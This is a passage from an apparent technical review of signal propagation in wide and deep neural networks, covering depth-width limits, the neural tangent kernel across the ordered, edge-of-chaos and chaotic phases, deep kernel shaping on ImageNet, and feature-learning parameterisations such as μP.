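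### Letting depth and width grow together

Another approach takes the depth $L$ and width $N$ to infinity at a fixed ratio, which keeps the accumulated fluctuations in the limit. Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, show that the covariance between inputs stays random in this limit. The outputs are Gaussian only conditional on this covariance, so no single kernel describes the network and the Gaussian process limit fails.

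In ordinary ReLU networks, correlations still go to 1 in this limit. In simulations with 150 layers of 150 neurons, they approached 1 faster than the infinite-width theory predicts. The random steps become smaller as the correlation $c$ approaches 1, so a step that happens to bring two inputs close together is hard to reverse.

To obtain a limit in which $c$ stays below 1, Li and colleagues make the activation function more linear as the network grows. They give it slope $1+s_+/\sqrt N$ for positive inputs and $1+s_-/\sqrt N$ for negative ones. The merging caused by the kink is proportional to the squared difference between the slopes, which is now of order $1/N$ per layer and adds up to a finite amount over $L$ layers. With $t=l/N$, the correlation follows a stochastic differential equation, an equation of motion with a random term:

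$$dc=\left[\frac{(s_+-s_-)^2}{2\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-c^2}-c\arccos c\right)-\frac{c(1-c^2)}2\right]dt+(1-c^2)\,dB_t .$$

Here $dB_t$ is a random Gaussian step with variance $dt$. The arccosine term is the familiar ReLU merging, and the other two terms come from the random weight matrices alone. Those two are present even in a linear network, where correlations never change in the infinite-width theory. The equation implies that $c$ in a linear network eventually approaches 1 or −1, with $1-|c|$ typically falling by a factor of $e$ every $N$ layers.

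If the slopes approach 1 more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$, all inputs merge at once, and if they approach it faster, the network becomes linear. In simulations, the equation matched the whole distribution of correlations in finite networks. It cannot describe recurrent networks, which reuse the same matrix at every step.

Residual networks accumulate less randomness. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, multiply the skip connection by $\alpha$ and a ReLU branch with $\sigma_w^2=2$ by $\lambda$. Let $b=\lambda^2/(\alpha^2+\lambda^2)$ be the share of the new squared length that comes from the branch. The main part of the variance of the log squared length is then

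$$\beta\approx\frac LN\left(4b+b^2\right).$$

Without a skip connection, $b=1$ and this is again $5L/N$. It falls to $2.25L/N$ when $\alpha^2=\lambda^2=1/2$, and to about $4/N$ in a deep network with $\alpha=1$ and branches scaled by $\lambda=1/\sqrt L$. Small branches therefore remove the accumulation with depth as well as the growth of the signal.

The full result has two further corrections, because slightly fewer than half the ReLU neurons are active and the skip connections correlate the activity of different layers. In simulations with 100 neurons per layer and equal weights on the skip and residual branches, the output distribution already differed clearly from the infinite-width prediction at 10 layers. The theorem relies on an unproved conjecture that the direction of the signal is close to uniformly random. Randomly flipping the sign of each neuron's input removes both corrections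 and the need for the conjecture.

### When depth does not amplify the errors

Away from the edge of chaos, greater depth does not always make the tangent kernel more variable. Seleznova and Kutyniok measured how much the kernel varied across random initialisations of ReLU and tanh networks with 50 to 500 neurons per layer. In the ordered phase the variation stayed small at every depth they tested, while in the chaotic phase it grew exponentially with $L/N$. A likely reason is that the kernel sums contributions from all layers, and when gradients vanish, as they do in the ordered phase, only the last few layers contribute. The kernel then behaves like that of a shallow network. However, deep networks in the ordered phase are hard to train.

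Batch normalisation has a similar effect on forward signals. Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2022), in *On Bridging the Gap between Mean Field and Finite Width*, compared the covariance matrix of a batch with its mean field prediction in linear networks of width 1,000. The error grew exponentially with depth in networks without normalisation, but with batch normalisation it settled at a constant level that fell as $1/\sqrt N$ with width $N$.

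They also prove a bound for common nonlinear activation functions. Up to constants and a logarithm, the relative error after $l$ layers is at most

$$e^{-\alpha l/2}+\frac{B}{\sqrt N},$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $\alpha$ is now the rate at which the network forgets its input. Every batch is drawn towards the same fixed point, so later layers erase old errors along with the differences between batches. The theory is accurate at great depth because so little of the original signal is left to predict.

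The proof assumes that the distribution of signals converges to a unique limit at a geometric rate. Joudaki and colleagues consider this plausible but do not prove it, and they do not calculate $\alpha$. The bound is also weak for ordinary batches. With $B=100$ and $N=1000$, the second term is about 3, which allows errors larger than the prediction itself. The simulations used batches of 5 and 10. The bound applies only to forward signals and does not limit how much the exploding gradients of such networks vary from one random draw to another.

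## What the random starting state predicts about training and accuracy

The recursions for $q$ and $c$ describe an untrained network. If the network is very wide, they also determine its neural tangent kernel, and therefore the whole course of its training.

### The neural tangent kernel

Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for input $x$, and let $\theta$ run over all its weights and biases. The neural tangent kernel is

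$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_\theta\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta}.$$

If the network's error on a training example $x'$ is $e$, a small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ corrects the output at $x$ by $\eta\,\Theta(x,x')\,e$, where $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that in an infinitely wide network this kernel stays fixed during training and depends only on the architecture and the initial variances. The training error then splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix of the training examples. Each step multiplies a part with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. At the largest usable learning rate, the slowest part needs a number of steps proportional to the matrix's condition number, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest.

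The kernel obeys a recursion over layers. It is simplest if training adjusts standard Gaussian numbers, which the network multiplies by $\sigma_w/\sqrt N$ to get its weights:

$$\Theta^{l+1}(x,x')=K^{l+1}(x,x')+\left[\sigma_w^2\int Dz_1Dz_2\,\phi'(u_1)\,\phi'(u_2)\right]\Theta^l(x,x').$$

The first term is the contribution of the new layer's weights, and $K$ is the covariance from the length and correlation maps. The second term contains the contributions of all earlier layers. The bracket is the slope of the correlation map, so it equals $\chi_1$ for an input paired with itself and approaches $\chi_{c^*}$ for two different inputs.

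### Fitting the data and predicting new data

*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, follows this recursion to great depth for tanh-like activation functions. With $m$ training examples the results are:

| | Ordered phase | Edge of chaos | Chaotic phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Theta(x,x)$ | $q^*/(1-\chi_1)$ | $l\,q^*$ | grows like $\chi_1^l$ |
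| $\Theta(x,x')$ | $q^*/(1-\chi_1)$ | $l\,q^*/3$ | $q^*c^*/(1-\chi_{c^*})$ |
| Condition number | grows like $\chi_1^{-l}/l$ | $(m+2)/2$ | approaches 1 |
| Predictions for new inputs | still depend on the data | shrink like $1/l$ | shrink like $l\,(\chi_{c^*}/\chi_1)^l$ |

The factor of 1/3 arises because inputs merge slowly at the edge of chaos, where $1-c\approx1/(\kappa l)$ and the slope of the correlation map is about $1-2/l$. Substituting $\Theta(x,x')=a\,l\,q^*$ into the recursion gives $a=1-2a$, so $a=1/3$. For ReLU, the slope is about $1-3/l$ and the factor is 1/4.

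In the chaotic phase, each example has a large kernel value with itself and a much smaller one with every other example. Training can therefore correct the examples one at a time, which makes it easy, but what the network learns about one image hardly affects its output for any other. Its predictions for new images shrink to zero over a depth scale $\xi_*$ given by

$$\frac1{\xi_*}=\frac1{\xi_c}+\frac1{\xi_\nabla}.$$

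At $\sigma_w^2=4$ and $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, this is only about 2.3 layers.

In the ordered phase, training time grows exponentially with depth, but a fully trained network could generalise at any depth. The differences between the entries of the kernel matrix shrink with depth but still reflect which inputs are alike. They shrink at the same rate for pairs of training examples as for pairs of one training and one new example, so the rate cancels out of the final predictions.

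To test this, the researchers trained convolutional networks without pooling on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, at 400 combinations of depth and weight variance. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network fitted all its training images but had a test accuracy of about 10 percent, which is chance. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, but networks that did train also generalised. A single dropout layer before the output can restore training in the ordered phase, because it acts like adding to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and keeps the condition number finite.

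### Where the kernel stops describing real networks

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that away from the edge of chaos, the kernel loses its dependence on the data exponentially fast with depth. On the edge, the kernel divided by the depth $L$ approaches its uninformative limit more slowly, at a rate of $\ln(L)/L$. They conclude that training with the kernel must fail in both the ordered and chaotic phases, which contradicts the table. But their bound covers only pairs of different inputs, and in the chaotic phase the growing diagonal keeps the kernel matrix well conditioned. Their experiments away from the edge used only ordered settings, so they did not test the chaotic phase, where the disagreement lies.

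The same experiments compared the kernel's predictions, computed from 10,000 MNIST images, with training by stochastic gradient descent. With 30 layers on the edge of chaos, the kernel reached 97.0 percent accuracy for ReLU and 97.3 for tanh, close to the 97.6 and 97.9 percent of trained networks. With 300 layers, the kernel did no better than chance, while trained networks reached 98.1 and 98.5 percent. The theory does not fully explain the kernel's drop to chance, because outputs that shrink like $1/l$ can still rank the classes correctly. Plain networks started in the ordered phase failed to train at both depths. The phase of the initial state therefore predicted which of these plain networks would train, even at a depth where the kernel no longer described their training.

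The zero-bias end of the edge is an exception to the loss of information. Combette and colleagues proved that the kernel there becomes proportional to the correlation $c$ between the outputs as depth grows, and this correlation still depends on the inputs. For tanh, the result follows from the recursion. With $\sigma_w^2=1$ and no biases, the length falls like $1/(2l)$, and the bracket that multiplies the previous layer's kernel is about $1-1/l$. Each layer therefore adds about $c/(2l)$ to the kernel and removes about $\Theta/l$, which balance when $\Theta=c/2$. A very deep network of this kind still learns similar things about similar inputs, provided it is much wider than it is deep.

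### Reshaping the activation function

A demanding practical test of the theory is to remove skip connections and normalisation from a modern image network and make it trainable again through its initial state alone. Initialising the network at the edge of chaos is not enough, because $\chi_1=1$ fixes only the slope of each layer's correlation map at $c=1$. A 100-layer ReLU network initialised at the edge still maps perpendicular inputs to outputs with a correlation of 0.996.

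*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) introduces deep kernel shaping, which instead controls the correlation map of the whole network, $C(c)$. The method replaces the activation function $\phi(h)$ with $\gamma\left(\phi(\alpha h+\beta)+\delta\right)$. The four constants keep every length at 1, set the slope of the length map to 1, and make $C(0)=0$ and $C'(1)=\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is usually 1.5.

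The last two conditions are enough to keep $C$ close to the identity. Any such map is a power series $C(c)=b_0+b_1c+b_2c^2+\dots$ with nonnegative coefficients that add up to 1. Since $C(0)=0$, we have $b_0=0$. The slope at 1 is $b_1+2b_2+3b_3+\dots$, which is at least $b_1+2(1-b_1)$, so $b_1\ge2-\zeta$. With $\zeta=1.5$, two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 leave the network with a correlation between 0.25 and 0.5, whatever its depth.

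In a plain network of 100 layers, each layer then has $\chi_1=1.5^{1/100}\approx1.004$. Deep kernel shaping therefore starts the network slightly inside the chaotic phase, by an amount that shrinks with depth. The squared gradient grows by a factor of only 1.5 from output to input. Choosing $\zeta=1$ would make the network exactly linear at the start, and its weights would have to move far before it could compute a nonlinear function. Caesar describes the same conflict in choosing a point on the edge of chaos, since only a linear network preserves distances exactly.

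ReLU has too few adjustable constants for this method, because scaling its input only scales its output. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope $\alpha$ instead of setting them to zero. With lengths held constant, each leaky ReLU layer raises the correlation between two inputs by $(1-\alpha)^2/(1+\alpha^2)$ times as much as a ReLU layer would. Zhang and colleagues choose $\alpha$ so that perpendicular inputs leave the whole network with a correlation of 0.9 or 0.95. A 100-layer network needs an $\alpha$ of about 0.57 to end at 0.9, a correlation that an ordinary ReLU network passes after about 13 layers.

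### The results on ImageNet

Martens and colleagues trained a 101-layer residual network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, after removing its skip connections and normalisation. With deep kernel shaping, this plain network trained as fast as the standard residual network, which nobody had achieved before. Matching that speed required K-FAC, an optimiser that uses estimates of the loss's curvature to adjust its steps. Shampoo, a similar optimiser, did nearly as well, but training with Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) was much slower. Plain networks with standard or edge-of-chaos initialisations trained more slowly even with K-FAC, so the optimiser alone was not sufficient. The shaped network's test accuracy was still a few percentage points below the standard network's.

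Zhang and colleagues narrowed this gap. After 90 passes through the data, their networks had these validation accuracies, in percent:

| Network | 50 layers, K-FAC | 50 layers, SGD | 101 layers, K-FAC | 101 layers, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard residual network | 76.4 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Skip connections, no normalisation, tailored leaky ReLU | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| Plain, tailored leaky ReLU | 74.6 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 70.0 |
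| Plain, ReLU on the edge of chaos | 72.6 | 63.7 | 71.8 | 41.6 |

After 180 training passes with K-FAC, the plain networks' accuracy was within 0.6 points of the standard network's at 50 layers and within 1.7 points at 101. Controlling the whole correlation map clearly works better than initialising at the edge of chaos, especially with SGD. But the extra 51 layers improved only the standard network's accuracy, by more than a point.

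The second and third rows also show that the initial correlations do not fully explain accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tuned 50-layer networks with and without skip connections so that perpendicular inputs gave outputs with a correlation of 0.9. With SGD, the network with skip connections was still 5 points more accurate. They suspect that the loss has less favourable curvature in plain networks, which would explain why K-FAC helps. In a longer experiment, SGD did catch up with K-FAC on the plain network, but needed just over twice as many passes.

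### The kernel limit has fixed features

The main objection to the kernel theory is that in the kernel limit, features, the quantities that hidden layers compute from an input, stay as they were at initialisation. Trained networks develop features suited to their data, and engineers often reuse these features for other tasks.

A network with one hidden layer shows why. Its output is

$$f=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^Nv_j\,\phi(h_j),$$

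with output weights $v_j$ of order 1. If training moves every $h_j$ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$ in the direction that $v_j$ favours, the $N$ small changes add up to a change of order 1 in $f$. The network can therefore fit its data while each neuron barely changes.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute that such a network learns no features, because the total change over all neurons does not vanish. They are right about the total change: each of the $N$ neurons contributes a squared change of order $1/N$, so the sum is of order 1. But the squared length of the feature vector is of order $N$, so its relative change still goes to zero. The result qualifies the description of this training as "lazy", but it does not show that features adapt substantially to the data in the infinite-width limit.

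### Limits in which features change

The features stay fixed because of how the weights and learning rates scale with width. If the output is divided by $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$, changes of order $1/\sqrt N$ in the neurons no longer affect it noticeably, so each $h_j$ has to move by an amount of order 1 to change the output. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) extended this idea to deep networks and classified the possible scalings. If training neither diverges nor leaves the output unchanged, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both.

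The maximal update parameterisation, μP, lets every layer change as much as possible during training without diverging. It gives hidden weights a variance proportional to $1/N$, as in the mean field recursions, but gives output weights one proportional to $1/N^2$. The output of an untrained network therefore tends to zero as the width grows.

Yang and Hu computed the μP limit for Word2Vec, a method that represents words as vectors and uses them to solve analogies. The vectors for American cities and states formed separate groups in this limit but were essentially random in the kernel limit. The infinitely wide μP network also solved more analogies than finite networks, whose accuracy approached that of the infinite network as their width increased. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) derives both the kernel and μP kinds of limit for general architectures and for adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

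The standard parameterisation leads to a kernel limit if the learning rate is small enough to keep training stable at infinite width. Real networks that use it still learn features, as *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) points out, because their width is finite and their training steps are often large.

### What the initial recursions still determine

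Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, give equations for the features throughout training. In outline, the pre-activation of a typical neuron at training time $t$ is

$$h^l(t)=u^l(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t(\text{effect of the weight changes at time }s)\,ds .$$

The first term is Gaussian, with a covariance set by the previous layer's current outputs. The constant $\gamma_0$ controls how much the features change, and $\gamma_0=0$ gives the fixed tangent kernel. At $t=0$ the integral vanishes for any $\gamma_0$, which leaves the recursion for $q$ and $c$, so the theory of untrained networks supplies the initial condition for the theory of trained ones. Its gradient independence assumption can fail during training, however, because training makes the forward and backward signals depend on each other. Bordelon and Pehlevan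 found settings where this assumption gives wrong predictions while their full equations remain accurate.

μP also leaves the choice of phase open. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* lists three requirements behind μP, one of which is that pre-activations have order 1 at initialisation. This requirement fixes how the weight variance depends on $N$ but not the constants $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. A plain μP network with $\chi_1=0.9$ therefore still starts with squared gradients that shrink by a tenth per layer, however wide it is.

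The initial weights still matter after features change. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tracks the signals in networks that contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts. In one μP regime, by the second training step, the initial weights acting on the changed features contribute to the next layer at the same order of magnitude as the changes in the weights. The random matrices of the mean field theory therefore still transmit signals during training, although their inputs are no longer those of an untrained network.

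Stable signals are only one requirement for a good start. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) stresses that the initial scale has to suit the learning rate and the size of the updates, and cites evidence that the diversity of the initial features matters separately. Even with μP, a learning rate tuned on a small network can fail on larger ones. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) found that such transfer with μP became clearly unstable at large sizes.
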